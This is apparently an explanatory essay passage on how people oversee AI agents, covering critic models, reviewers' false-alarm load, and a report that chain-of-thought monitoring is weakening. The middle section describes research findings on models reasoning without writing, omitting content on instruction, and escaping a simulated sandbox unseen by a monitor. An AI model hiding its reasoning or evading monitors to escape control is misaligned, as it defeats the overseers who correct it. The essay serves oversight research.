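A critic is a second AI that reads the first one's work and points out where a person should look. Unlike the automated check on commands, which acts by itself, a critic leaves the decision to the person. Marc Lackenby's proof, in which an agent found a gap and he filled it, shows how well this can work.

Suppose the ordinary reviewer in the earlier example has a critic that flags 90% of the day's 50 faulty actions and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer then has about 543 actions to check, which takes four and a half hours. If they catch 70% of the flagged faults, about 18 faults get through, down from 43 without the critic. If they catch only 14%, as they did without the critic, 44 get through, so the critic has not helped.

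Which of these happens depends partly on how people respond to false alarms. Only one flag in twelve would be right. That is a much higher rate than the one in 200 actions that are faulty, but the reviewer may still learn to dismiss flags quickly. Most of the reviewer's work would come from sound actions flagged by mistake, so a critic that raised fewer false alarms would help more than one that caught a few extra faults.

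People may also treat silence from a critic as approval. Mitchell and colleagues warn that AI explanations can increase misplaced trust, and a critic's comments could have the same effect. People would then be less likely than before to check for the faults it misses. Mitchell and colleagues also propose, but do not test, "guardian agents" that watch for signs of a tiring reviewer and raise an alert.

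Critics mainly help detect errors. A critic could also help the user judge goals by listing choices the agent made that the user never asked for, such as how long it takes for a deletion to become permanent, but this would work only if the user cared about those choices.

### When models write down less of their reasoning

Reviewers can often see an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, because models usually write out their reasoning as they work. It is typical to have one AI monitor another by reading both, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release. In December 2026, AISI researchers reported that this kind of monitoring is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties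 it depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The article gives no figures on how often they do so without being told.

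AISI also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. One was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes came to about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

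The escape test shows how much a monitor can miss when it sees only a model's actions, and this would happen more often if models reasoned without writing. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. Models that predict text better in their initial training also tend to reason better without writing. On this account, the same progress that makes agents useful also makes them harder to monitor, though OpenAI calls its measures imperfect.

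Losing the written reasoning could matter for human control of goals even when no agent is trying to escape oversight. A user reading it might have seen that the agent took "delete" to mean "delete permanently". If the agent makes such choices without writing them down, the user finds out from the finished software, or from a customer who wants a deleted record back. Asking agents to list their assumptions would help only if the lists are complete.

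### Practice without AI

If people can rely less on what a model shows them, their own knowledge of the work matters more. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do their job without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, and retrain from time to time. The aim is to protect individual skills and make sure that somebody in the organisation still understands the work well enough to oversee it.

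The evidence for their proposal is indirect. The Trio experiment and the Polish colonoscopy study both suggest that people lose something when they rely on AI, but neither shows that an occasional day without it would bring the skill back.

Practice at producing work may also be the wrong kind, since seeing an aid fail was what helped Manzey's trainees. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) includes an exercise closer to what overseers do. Participants improve an AI agent's plan without any AI help, fixing bad reasoning, adding missing steps and cutting irrelevant ones. They then read the agent's finished output and write their own critique and next instructions. An engineer who did this every week would practise judging plans as well as results, so it might also help with goals, which a day of unaided coding probably wouldn't.

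Any such practice takes working time, and employers who count output will be tempted to drop it. An employer could test whether it is worth the time by assigning a random half of its reviewers a weekly unaided exercise, planting the same errors in everyone's work, and comparing d′ between the two groups. Six months would be a reasonable minimum for the test, since the drop in Poland appeared over a few months and nobody knows how quickly such a skill returns.
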